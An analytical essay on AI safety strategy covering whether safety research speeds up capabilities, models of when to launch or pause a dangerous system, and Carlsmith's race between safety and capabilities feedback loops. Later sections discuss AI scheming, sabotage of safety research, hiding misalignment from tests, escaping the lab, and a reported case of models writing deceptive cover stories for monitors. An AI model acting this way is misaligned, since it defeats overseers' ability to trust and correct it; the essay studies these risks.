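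This extension describes the bet behind automated alignment research better than the original model does. AI will speed up both the technology and the safety work, which lowers total risk only if the safety work speeds up enough. A company could therefore truthfully report that its alignment research is going much faster than before, even though the world is in more danger.

### Does safety research speed up the danger?

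In AI, the same research often advances both technology and safety, which the counterexample treats as separate. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. After OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, some people in the field thought that this safety research had set off a commercial race.

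Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that RLHF mattered little to commercial success at the time, since imitating human examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway. A commenter on the post found this hard to believe just after ChatGPT's success, because RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. The physicist Michael Nielsen has argued more broadly that practical alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities by making AI more attractive to customers and investors.

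If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it did little harm, but it also deserves little credit for whatever good RLHF has done.

The AI company Conjecture argued against this reasoning in a 2023 post, *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. It said that few people worked at the frontier of AI, so nobody should assume that an idea obvious to them would soon occur to others. If every alignment researcher made that assumption, their small accelerations would add up. Conjecture also argued that progress compounds, so a small advance now could bring catastrophe much closer. Since money and prestige already favour capabilities research, it wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone sped up AI for the sake of alignment.

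Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the argument about compounding was wrong. Suppose that AI capability grows exponentially and a discovery advances it by as much as the rest of the field would have achieved in a month. AI then reaches every later level one month sooner, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. Shah also pointed out that the "small" step in Conjecture's graph was equivalent to a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe.

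Conjecture answered that an extra $2 billion of investment growing at 20% a year would be worth far more after ten years. That is true, but the deadline depends on the gap in time, which stays the same under any law of growth in which the speed of progress depends only on the level reached. A one-month step brings the deadline forward by more than a month only if it also speeds up progress at a given level, perhaps by attracting investment. Conjecture made this stronger argument too, using the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. On Conjecture's account, the technique made models more impressive and drew more money into the field. Another commenter thought that laboratories had already discussed the idea many times and that keeping it quiet had delayed almost nothing.

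### Overhangs and the value of later time

Christiano's other defence concerns capability overhangs, which are gaps between what people could already get AI to do and what they have got it to do. If researchers avoid an easy improvement while computing power keeps growing, somebody will eventually make it and capabilities will jump. Making it earlier uses up some of the progress that would otherwise have come later, so later progress is slower, which makes up for part of the lost time.

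In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano used rough numbers to suggest that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and training new researchers all take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, which breaks even if later time is twice as valuable for safety. If it got back only a tenth of a year, later time would have to be ten times as valuable.

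Christiano thinks time is much more valuable later, since researchers can study dangerous behaviour better in systems that are nearly dangerous, and society takes a risk more seriously when it is close. He guessed that most of the safety community's work at the time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. On this view, building GPT-3 in 2010, a decade early, would probably have left the world better off, because people would have had longer to respond and later progress would have been slower.

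There is little evidence for Christiano's "really strong bet" that faster progress now means slower progress later. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, described preliminary work on AI and other technologies in which large advances didn't seem to slow the progress that followed. The data were limited and the group had done no rigorous statistics, but the finding counts somewhat against Christiano's claim.

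Conjecture objected that nobody can draw a clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability, and that each advance made before alignment is solved risks catastrophe, with the risk growing as AI improves. Another commenter described two extreme cases. If an unclosed overhang is the only thing preventing dangerous AI, closing it is plainly bad. If dangerous AI will arrive on a fixed date regardless, and closing the overhang now only means slower progress before that date, closing it is good. Real cases lie between these extremes, and nobody can be confident enough about the future to know that they are in the second.

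Christiano and Conjecture disagreed less than their arguments suggest. Christiano thought faster progress had probably gone from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. Conjecture agreed there had been a turning point but placed it slightly earlier, around GPT-2. So by 2023 Christiano was arguing that acceleration did less harm than people assumed, not that it was beneficial.

Christiano's argument also differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. In their basic model, time spent near dangerous technology adds risk, because state risk accumulates. Christiano wants more time there, because that is when preparation works best. Both can be right. Extra months with a nearly dangerous system reduce total risk if they lower the risk of the next launch by more than the system adds while it runs. The best length of the wait depends on how fast these two amounts change.

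### How large is the side effect?

One commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* complained that the debate needed numbers and offered a simple estimate with three factors:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, at 1% to 10%.
- B is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
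- C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10.

A month of safety research moves capabilities forward by A × B months, and each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The harm is therefore A × B × C times the benefit, or 1% to 10% of it. The commenter's best guess was about 1%, because capabilities research is only part of what brings dangerous AI closer. On these numbers, researchers shouldn't worry much about side effects when they choose a safety project, and avoiding whole areas of safety research would do far more harm than the side effects.

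The dispute is over the value of B. The commenter had the impression that many people in the field put it near 100%, or even near 1,000% for the best alignment work. At 100%, the harm would be 10% to 100% of the benefit. At 1,000%, the harm would be one to ten times the benefit.

The estimate was about people who speed up capabilities by accident. Conjecture said its main concern was deliberate capabilities work that people justify as helpful to alignment, and building an automated alignment researcher is much closer to that. Leike acknowledged that a system that can do alignment research can probably do ordinary machine-learning research even better, so a B of 100% is a modest guess. If A is 10% and C is 10, the harm would cancel the whole benefit.

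The commenter set C at 10 partly because alignment research was only a small part of the world's useful preparation. C might fall, however, if automated researchers came to do most of that preparation, because a month of their progress would then be worth more. With C at 2, the harm would be 20% of the benefit. Leike's reply that companies will automate machine-learning research anyway would reduce the harm further, but Christiano made the same argument about RLHF, and it weakens with every developer that relies on it.

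## How long to hold a dangerous system back

A developer with a dangerous system can launch it now or hold it back while researchers make it safer. Waiting lowers the transition risk but lets state risk build up. Bostrom credits a minimal model of this trade-off to Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which gives a short rule for when to stop waiting.

### When another year costs more than it gains

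Suppose that background dangers have a hazard rate of d a year. The transition risk starts at q0 and falls at a rate of r a year as safety research goes on. If developers launch after t years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

S(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − q0 e^(−rt)).

This model uses the two-stage formula again, but developers now choose how long the first stage lasts. It assumes that humanity is permanently safe if the launch succeeds and goes extinct if it fails.

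To find the best launch date, compare what a little more waiting gains with what it costs. If the transition risk is currently q, waiting lowers it at a rate of rq. Waiting also exposes people to the hazard d, but this only matters in the worlds where the launch would have succeeded, which are a fraction 1 − q of the total. So waiting pays as long as rq is greater than d(1 − q), and developers should launch when

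q = d/(r + d).

If r is 10% and d is 0.1%, developers should launch when the transition risk reaches about 1%. If d is 1%, they should launch at about 9%. At this higher hazard, if the transition risk is 30%, another year of research gains about 3 percentage points and loses about 0.7, so launching would be premature. If the transition risk is 5%, another year gains half a point and loses almost a full point, so developers have already waited too long.

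The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the threshold, but not the threshold itself. If the risk starts at 30%, the wait is 34 years if d is 0.1% and 12 years if d is 1%.

If safety research makes no progress (r = 0), the threshold is 100%, so under the rule developers should launch however dangerous the system is. This is because a constant background hazard eventually kills everyone, and even a tiny chance of permanent safety is better than none. The conclusion assumes that only superintelligence can ever lower the background hazard. If people have any other way to make the world lastingly safer, launching a system that is almost certain to cause catastrophe would be a terrible mistake.

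### Why a threatened government launches sooner

A decision-maker may face more danger than humanity does. A government in a nuclear standoff, for example, could lose its whole country in a war that most of humanity would survive. Suppose it estimates its own hazard at 1% a year, while the hazard of human extinction is 0.1% a year. With safety progress of 10% a year, it will want to launch once the transition risk falls to about 9%, although humanity would do best to wait until the risk falls to 1%.

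Binder concludes that spreading a safety technique can raise total risk. For example, if researchers publish a technique that cuts the transition risk from 12% to 8%, a government that would have held back at 12% launches at 8%. Binder calls this risk compensation, by analogy with people who take more risks when they are better protected.

The argument also assumes that delaying the launch would bring something better, such as a treaty or a way to stop that government from launching. Otherwise, if safety research continues at 10% a year, the government reaches its threshold in just under three years without the technique and then launches at 9%. Publishing the technique would only have brought that launch forward and made it slightly safer. The worry is therefore weak unless there is a real prospect of restraining the less careful actors.

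### Adding the danger of the research systems

Binder takes the hazard and the rate of safety progress as given. Using dangerous AI for the research changes both. We can add this to the model by supposing that the research systems add a hazard of h a year while they run and also raise r. The derivation is the same as before, with d + h in place of d.

The chance of survival at the best launch date then depends on only two numbers. One is the starting risk q0, and the other is x, the total hazard divided by the rate of safety progress:

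S = 1/(1 + x) × (x / ((1 + x) q0))^x, where x = (d + h)/r.

As long as the starting risk is above the launch threshold, a lower x always improves the chance of survival. AI help therefore lowers total risk only if it multiplies safety progress by more than it multiplies the hazard people face while the system is held back.

The figures in the table are all invented. The transition risk starts at 30%. AI raises r from 10% to 50% a year and adds a hazard of 2% a year. These are continuous rates, so an r of 50% lowers the transition risk by 39% over a year.

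| Background hazard | Research by people alone | Research with dangerous AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% a year | Launch after 34 years, 96% survival | Launch after 4 years, 88% survival |
| 1% a year | Launch after 12 years, 81% survival | Launch after 3.3 years, 85% survival |
| 5% a year | Launch at once, 70% survival | Launch after 1.8 years, 77% survival |

In these examples, AI makes safety progress five times as fast but adds a hazard of 2% a year. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the total hazard becomes 21 times as high, so total risk rises despite the shorter wait. If the background hazard is 1% a year, the total hazard only triples, so total risk falls. In general, a fivefold speedup doesn't raise total risk as long as the added hazard is at most four times the background hazard, which is 0.4% a year in the first case and 4% in the second.

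The safer the world is without AI, the harder it is to justify dangerous help, because waiting is less risky. In the first row, AI help also makes the danger come sooner. People working alone face a 3% chance of catastrophe during a 34-year wait, while those using AI face an 8% chance within four years.

The first row assumes that somebody can hold superintelligence back for 34 years. If developers have to launch within four years, research by people alone gives an 80% chance of survival, because the transition risk will have fallen only to 20%. Research with AI still gives 88%. A deadline can therefore make research with AI the better option even when the background hazard is low.

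Reckless rivals raise d, since a catastrophe they cause is as final as any other. The third row might describe a world in which rivals have a 5% chance each year of launching something disastrous. People working without AI help should then launch immediately at a transition risk of 30%, because that is already below the 33% threshold. With AI help, it's worth waiting almost two years to bring the risk down to 12%.

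A company should be careful with this reasoning, because the company itself is part of the background hazard its rivals face. If each company accepts a higher launch risk in response to the others, each becomes more dangerous to the rest, and they all have reason to accept even more risk.

### Safety research before and after the system exists

So far we have assumed that safety research advances at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, because researchers can learn much more once they have the system they intend to launch.

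Bostrom's models also differ from Binder's in that they measure the life expectancy of people alive today, so the main harm of waiting is that about one person in 40 dies each year from ordinary causes. Replacing d with 2.5% in Binder's rule, with safety progress of 10%, gives a launch threshold of 20%. Bostrom's basic formula gives just under 19%. Counting these deaths is the main reason he accepts launch risks so much higher than 1%. Under his simplest comparison, between launching now and never launching, a risk of up to 97% would be acceptable.

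In the basic model, the best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, developers should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years. The wait shrinks to 3.9 years at 50% a year and 1.7 years at 90%, because the safety work is soon done. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper recoded the model and found one wrong entry in the table of results. The formula confirms that with a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be about 31 years, not 14.

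The more detailed model divides the future into phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could launch. Bostrom calls this system artificial general intelligence (AGI) and deliberately doesn't say where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. During phase 1, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over to AGI.

Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between building the system and launching it at scale. Researchers can examine the actual system, run it in confined settings, look for ways it fails while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with the safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall". Researchers do the most useful work first, so progress then slows through four subphases, 2a to 2d.

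The risk at launch is the starting risk multiplied by one factor for each phase. If a phase lasts t years and the risk falls by a fraction g each year, the factor for that phase is (1 − g)^t. The table applies this to one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, starting from a risk of 50%.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: weaker systems only | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
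| 2a: first work on the real system | 3.6 months | 70% | 27% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| 2c: back to the old pace | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| 2d: slow fundamental research | No limit | 2% | 13% after ten years |

The first 1.3 years with the real system cut the risk almost in half, and the next five years reduce it by only another four or five percentage points. In this scenario the best pause is 1.3 years, so developers should launch as soon as the burst ends.

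### Hurrying towards the pause

If time with the real system is so valuable, developers might want to reach it sooner. Bostrom works out what they should do if they can also shorten phase 1 as much as they like. The dates below, counted from the start of phase 1, come from his results for the same scenario, and the launch risks follow from his formula.

| Starting risk | Launch date if phase 1 takes 5 years | Risk at launch | Launch date if phase 1 can be shorter | Risk at launch |
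| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.3 years | 2.7% | 0.3 years | 3.5% |
| 20% | 5.8 years | 9% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 20% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 7.2 years | 31% | 7.2 years | 31% |
| 99% | 10.7 years | 32% | 10.7 years | 32% |

For starting risks up to 50%, the best plan is to skip phase 1 and then pause for 3.6 months to 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he doubts that anyone can change the length of phase 1 much, because technical difficulty and competition largely determine it. The length of the pause may be more a matter of choice, and small changes to it probably matter more than small changes to phase 1.

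Hurrying is best here because the model includes the years of life people gain from an earlier success. With a starting risk of 50%, skipping phase 1 brings the launch forward by five years but raises its risk by six percentage points. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, that would be worthwhile if the background hazard were above about 1.5% a year. With a starting risk of 20%, a hazard of about 0.3% a year would be enough. So the case for hurrying is much stronger when the system is already fairly safe.

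In the lower rows, a developer that follows the best plan may still launch a system with almost a one in three chance of killing everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds the acceleration that Bostrom argues for abhorrent, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody took such a step. Bostrom states that he considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work, but Haggstrom thinks this lets him disown the reckless recommendations that follow.

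### Does the burst really happen?

The whole plan to hurry and then pause depends on the burst in phases 2a and 2b. Bostrom's reasons for expecting one are sensible, but he chose the figures of 70% and 25% a year to illustrate the idea and has no measurements to support them.

The results follow these choices closely. Bostrom gives the best pause for each combination of eight scenarios and seven starting risks, which makes 56 cases. In 12 of them the best pause is zero. In 32 of the other 44, it lasts exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when phases 2a, 2b and 2c end. So in most cases the pause lasts as long as he assumed its productive part would. The results can't be used to decide how long a real pause should last, because nobody knows how long its productive part would be.

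Counting on a burst of safety progress would be dangerous if the burst never came. Suppose that developers start from a risk of 50%, rush through phase 1, and find that safety research on the real system still lowers the risk by only 5% a year. If they launch after a pause of 1.3 years, the risk is 47% instead of the 26% they expected. Had they spent five years on phase 1 first, it would be 36%. They could make up for this by extending the pause, if their rivals let them.

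The main version of the model also leaves out the danger of using the new system for safety research, even though that research is part of the burst. The break-even formula gives the largest early risk that developers could accept before launching at once would be safer. If the risk is 39% when the system arrives and 20% after 1.3 years, they could accept an early risk of up to 23% over that time. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by the same proportion, they could accept only about 2.5%. A burst is therefore most valuable for the systems that are most dangerous to work with. Developers would ideally study a system in what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, where it can help greatly but cannot disempower humanity.

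Bostrom considers a related danger, that systems close to AGI might spread biological weapons or set off a war. One version of the model therefore doubles the yearly death rate during phase 2. With a starting risk of 99%, this shortens the best pause in the scenario above from 5.7 years to 1.3 years. A hazard from a company's own research systems would be different, since the company can run fewer of them or switch them off.

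The case for the burst also depends on researchers studying the system that developers will launch. If that system helps to build a more capable successor during the pause, some of what researchers learn may no longer apply. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, expects a crucial "phase shift" in models, according to Reed's account of an interview. If that shift came between the system studied and the system launched, much of the burst could be wasted.

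Irving also disagrees with the advice to hurry first. He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years and thinks governments should slow the race now. He believes the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but he thinks nobody has a strong argument that they will. If he is right about the timing, saving all the caution for a pause at the end is risky.

### Letting tests decide the launch date

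In the models so far, developers know how dangerous the system is. In reality, they would have to find out, and what they learn should affect when they launch. Bostrom adds this to the phase model. In his version, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers the true risk through the same phases as before.

Developers run a test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk has a 40% chance of failing the test. Developers then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Every 0.05 years, or about 18 days, they choose between launching and waiting. Bostrom solves the problem by computer, working backwards from the end. The solution is a policy that gives the best choice for each date and set of beliefs, rather than a launch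 date fixed in advance.

The first test in phase 2a, for example, takes place after about ten weeks, when safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. Developers should then lower their estimate to 24% if the system passes and raise it to 64% if it fails. A single pass is encouraging, but it isn't enough to distinguish a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk.

In the scenario where the system already exists, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. Tests lengthen the average wait to about five years and lower the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. With tests, developers wait an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was 1%, 4.9 years if it was 50%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. They hold back even a very safe system for more than a year because nobody knows at first that it is safe.

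Tests can also raise the launch risk. In a second scenario, with faster progress in phase 2c, they cut the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the average launch risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers use the information mainly to launch sooner. This is an improvement by Bostrom's measure, under which earlier success counts for more. But if the only aim is human survival, the tests make the outcome worse unless the background hazard is above roughly 0.9% a year.

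Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. The model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often, which may be wrong for a system that knows it is being watched. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, and points to growing evidence that existing systems are beginning to develop such awareness. If the three most dangerous kinds of system in the model always passed, developers should raise their estimate of the average risk slightly, to 41%, after a system passes the first test, because dangerous systems would pass more often than safe ones.

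One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper also worried that developers might never launch, because they could run the model, get a wait of three years, and get the same answer when they ran it again a year later. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the best time to launch is when the risk reaches a fixed threshold. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years at first and 8.4 years a year later. The wait would stay the same only if safety research had stalled.

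Real people may still delay the launch. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. At any given time, the people in charge might also be fairly young and healthy, and so prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent repeated delays, but that a single dominant developer or an international body might keep postponing.

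### How a pause can go wrong

In these models, a pause is only a period of waiting, but people would have to agree to a real one and enforce it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe that doesn't come, they may lose the public's trust. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban, or leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

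In other cases, the work continues where fewer people can see it. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret, and an exemption for national security could shift research to the military. Countries might cheat on a treaty or go to war over accusations of cheating. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, the resulting overhang could make progress explosive when the pause ended.

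The politics could also turn out badly. Bostrom mentions regulation that creates paperwork without reducing risk, economic recession, violent extremism, a backlash from AI companies that marginalises safety researchers, and an enforcement system that becomes totalitarian. He grants that even failed campaigns for a pause could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety work.

A commenter replied that much of this list describes failed pauses. A real pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms, so there would be no overhang. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and the commenter argued that large data centres are, for now, no harder to control. This is a fair defence of a successful pause, but people who campaign for a pause can't be sure of getting a successful one, so they have to consider how likely it is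 to fail.

The phase model can be used to estimate how high a chance of collapse is tolerable when extending a pause. In one example, a developer has finished phase 2a and faces a launch risk of 27%, which another year of pausing would lower to 20%. If the pause collapses instead, a rival launches a system with a risk of 39%, the level before any of the burst. Pausing for the extra year still lowers the expected risk as long as the chance of collapse is below about 36%. So a pause can be worth attempting even with a substantial chance of collapsing, provided that the extra year lowers the risk by that much.

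How fragile a pause is depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and military secrecy. An international ban could close loopholes if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. He also suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

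The leading developer probably can't pause for long enough on its own. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months and says it is unclear who is ahead. A lead that short might cover phase 2a, which lowers the risk from 39% to 27% in the example. It would not cover the year of phase 2b, which lowers the risk to 20%, unless competitors stopped too. Even the shorter pause needs a company willing to pause first, and Irving says in Reed's account that the heads of the laboratories "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

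## The race between safety research and capabilities research

How long developers would have to pause depends on how far safety research lags behind capabilities research when they stop, and on how fast it moves with AI's help. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) presents a simple model of this race. Carlsmith uses the model in later essays to consider when a pause would do the most good.

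### The capability frontier and the safety range

The model puts the power of AI systems on a single scale. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. The developer's safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The developer avoids catastrophe as long as its frontier stays inside this range.

Safety progress extends the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely, capability restraint holds back the frontier of capabilities, and risk evaluation shows people how close the frontier is to the limit of that range. Carlsmith compares developers to explorers in a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak torch for finding it (risk evaluation). Capability restraint is their ability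 to stand still until the way is clear, which would not protect them if they had no torch to find the slime.

Wentworth, commenting on a later essay by Carlsmith, doubts that the safety range is well defined. The most powerful system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far more powerful than what it could deploy safely with its actual managers and habits. Each developer also has its own frontier and range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Wentworth also argues that the frontier and the range are far from independent, and doubts that most interventions affect only one of them. Carlsmith accepts most of this but defends the model as a useful simplification, which seems fair as long as nobody assumes that one careful company's progress makes the world safer.

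### Two feedback loops

In the capabilities feedback loop, AI helps researchers build more capable AI, which then helps them even more. In the safety feedback loop, people use safe AI to help extend the safety range, so that they can safely use more capable AI for the next round of safety work. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop can either outpace the capabilities loop or help people restrain it. Besides doing alignment research, AI could secure computer networks against rogue systems, forecast risks, or help rival countries check that each is keeping an agreement.

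The safety loop is more fragile than the capabilities loop because it needs AI whose work people can trust. Any capable AI can drive the capabilities loop, whether or not it is safe. Holding back frontier AI also slows the safety loop, because researchers then have to make do with the assistants they already have.

Some sceptics deny that safety research has a feedback loop comparable to the one in capabilities research. They see no reason to expect AI to help safety research as much as capabilities research, so they expect each new generation of AI to widen the gap between the two. On this view, only a halt to capabilities research would give safety research an advantage.

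Supporters of automation reply that AI could do a huge amount of work. Suppose a company could run the equivalent of 3 million top researchers and put a fifth of them on safety. In two months they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work, as much as 10,000 people could do in ten years. That might be enough even if capabilities research got four times as much. But this argument depends on having AI that already tries hard at work nobody can check, and sceptics doubt that anyone will have such AI in time.

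### What equal acceleration does

To illustrate what AI help changes, suppose that people working without AI would take a hypothetical 4 years to reach dangerous capability and 10 years to reach adequate safety.

| Speed of research | Dangerous capability | Adequate safety | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 4 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| AI makes both 5 times as fast | 0.8 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
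| Capabilities 5 times as fast, safety twice as fast | 0.8 years | 5 years | 4.2 years |
| Capabilities 5 times as fast, safety 12.5 times | 0.8 years | 0.8 years | None |

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, dangerous capability still arrives first. With a fivefold speedup, it arrives in 0.8 years instead of 4. Without restraint, the speedup only brings the catastrophe forward. For safety research to succeed in time, AI would have to speed it up at least two and a half times as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

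Equal acceleration does make the pause that safety research needs to catch up much shorter. Safety research is six years of human work behind, which would take a six-year pause to make up before the AI tools exist, but only 1.2 years with them. If the world could manage only two years of pausing in total, pausing early would leave safety research four years of human work short. Waiting to pause until the tools exist would let it catch up with almost ten months to spare.

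This argument for saving restraint until later considers only time, but a late pause means spending the extra time alongside AI systems that may themselves be dangerous. In the timing model, if those systems speed up research fivefold, a late pause is safer as long as they add no more than four times the background hazard.

### The sweet spot and what lies beyond it

On this reasoning, the best time to pause is in the sweet spot, where AI can help greatly but cannot disempower humanity. Containment measures such as better computer security and monitoring would widen the sweet spot by letting people work safely with more capable systems, and AI could help build both.

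The sweet spot may also differ by task. AI might be able to help verify a treaty before it can do good alignment research, in which case it could help provide the time that alignment research needs.

Carlsmith calls the next stretch of capability the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to. The danger is greater if a single system could do this easily than if many would have to cooperate in a difficult plan. AI could still help with safety research at this stage, but people would already need to know enough about shaping its motives to trust it. Carlsmith expects anyone who builds superintelligence to have to enter this zone eventually, because he doubts that limiting what such a system can do would be enough to keep it safe.

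AI might become dangerous before it becomes very useful, which would leave no sweet spot. Carlsmith argues that a system able to take over would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as top human experts, since it would eventually have to solve the problem for its own purposes. If so, useful AI should arrive no later than dangerous AI, but perhaps only slightly earlier. If the sweet spot covers the last year of capabilities work at human speed, it will last about ten weeks once AI makes that work five times as fast. People might also fail to get good work out of the AI in that time, or not notice that they are in the sweet spot.

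### Can people brake at the last moment?

Delaying restraint so that more is available later makes sense only if the total amount is fixed. Carlsmith points out that early restraint may make later restraint easier. Governments and companies would practise cooperating, set up inspections, and come to see a pause as a real option. Racing would instead build momentum, and he thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races "to the brink of destruction" while promising to stop at the last possible second.

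Practice at pausing could easily be worth more than the research time a pause provides. Suppose the world has a 30% chance of managing the 1.2-year pause if it has never paused before, and a 50% chance if it has. A six-month pause now would shorten the later one only to 1.1 years, which is hardly worth the trouble on its own, but it would also raise the chance of the later pause happening by 20 percentage points.

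Carlsmith doesn't think either side has a decisive argument. But much of what makes a late pause possible, such as a register of large data centres and an agreed way to inspect them, doesn't require anyone to stop work now. People can set these up early and still save most of the pausing for later.

### Objections to relying on AI's help

Evaluation failures, sabotage and takeover are the dangers that Carlsmith considers most fundamental.

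An evaluation failure happens when people can't tell whether the AI is doing good safety research, so they can't train it to do better or know when to rely on it. Carlsmith argues that capabilities research has the same problem, since a model that cheats on coding tests or flatters its users is a poor capabilities researcher too. These faults will slow the capabilities loop until companies fix them, which they have a commercial reason to do. He would begin by automating experimental safety research, which he thinks people can judge about as well as they judge biology or physics, and use the results to develop better checks on conceptual work. He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances. This is a sensible order of work, but the comparison with capabilities research is imperfect, because an error in safety research, unlike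 a faulty product that loses customers, can stay hidden until a much more powerful system is running.

An AI that wanted power would have a reason to sabotage safety research while doing excellent capabilities research, since better safety methods would hinder it and more capable successors might share its aims. This differential sabotage would be worse than ordinary incompetence. Capabilities research could become roughly five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, as in one row of the table.

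Carlsmith answers that the first AI systems good enough for the job may not be scheming, or secretly pursuing power. Researchers could also learn to detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, people could use AI that might be scheming, but only for work they can check very thoroughly, and only until that work produces a way to rule scheming out. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would first look for another plan, such as a pause.

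His hope that early systems will be honest rested partly on the models of 2025, which he thought very unlikely to be scheming. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, gives some reason to doubt it. The sources said that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. This doesn't prove that any of them has a long-term plan to gain power, since a model might do it just to get away with cheating on a test, but it does make honesty a poor default assumption.

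AI capable of helping with alignment research might also be able to go rogue, for example by copying itself out of the laboratory or manipulating its overseers. Carlsmith relies on a sweet spot where AI can help and people can still prevent such actions. He argues that a research system needs to match top human experts but need not be a superintelligence, and that people can restrict what it has access to. He grants that alignment research is riskier than many other sciences, since it involves topics such as human psychology and computer security. But models trained on the internet already know about those topics, so the extra risk seems to him worth taking. He may be right, but a system that studies how people oversee AI will probably learn more about evading oversight than it could from the internet.

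Carlsmith says less about the practical objections, which he considers just as serious. AI may become good at capabilities research well before it becomes good at safety research. Even if it doesn't, there may be too little time left to use it for safety research, or companies may not invest enough in safety, as happened with OpenAI's superalignment team. Carlsmith admits he has no "fancy" answers. People have to do the tedious work of making AI good at safety research, pay for the computing power, and make the time.

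AI abilities look especially likely to arrive unevenly. In 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A proof is much easier to check than an argument that an alignment method will work on a superintelligence. If AI advances fastest where checking is easy, it could excel at mathematics and coding while the hardest parts of safety research still depend on people.

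Carlsmith also worries that the plan to use AI to speed up alignment research could make people complacent about how much they still have to do themselves, or give companies an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Companies can benefit from such a plan whether or not it works.

### The view that alignment must come first

Conjecture and MIRI consider these objections fatal. Leahy and colleagues argue that using AI to align AI "never pays the cost of alignment" and that the strategy assumes unaligned systems will at some point become trustworthy, without explaining how.

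MIRI's leaders doubt that people can solve alignment without AI either. In early 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted to stop AI development, enhance human intelligence, and leave the problem to the smarter people. One way to enhance intelligence would be whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer.

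Carlsmith's best answer to the ordering objection is again the sweet spot. If an AI has no way to take over, people can get useful work from it without first giving it good motives, as long as they can contain it and check its work. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether containment and checking will work on an AI good enough to make a difference. Once AI could take over, alignment has to come first, as Conjecture argues and Carlsmith agrees.

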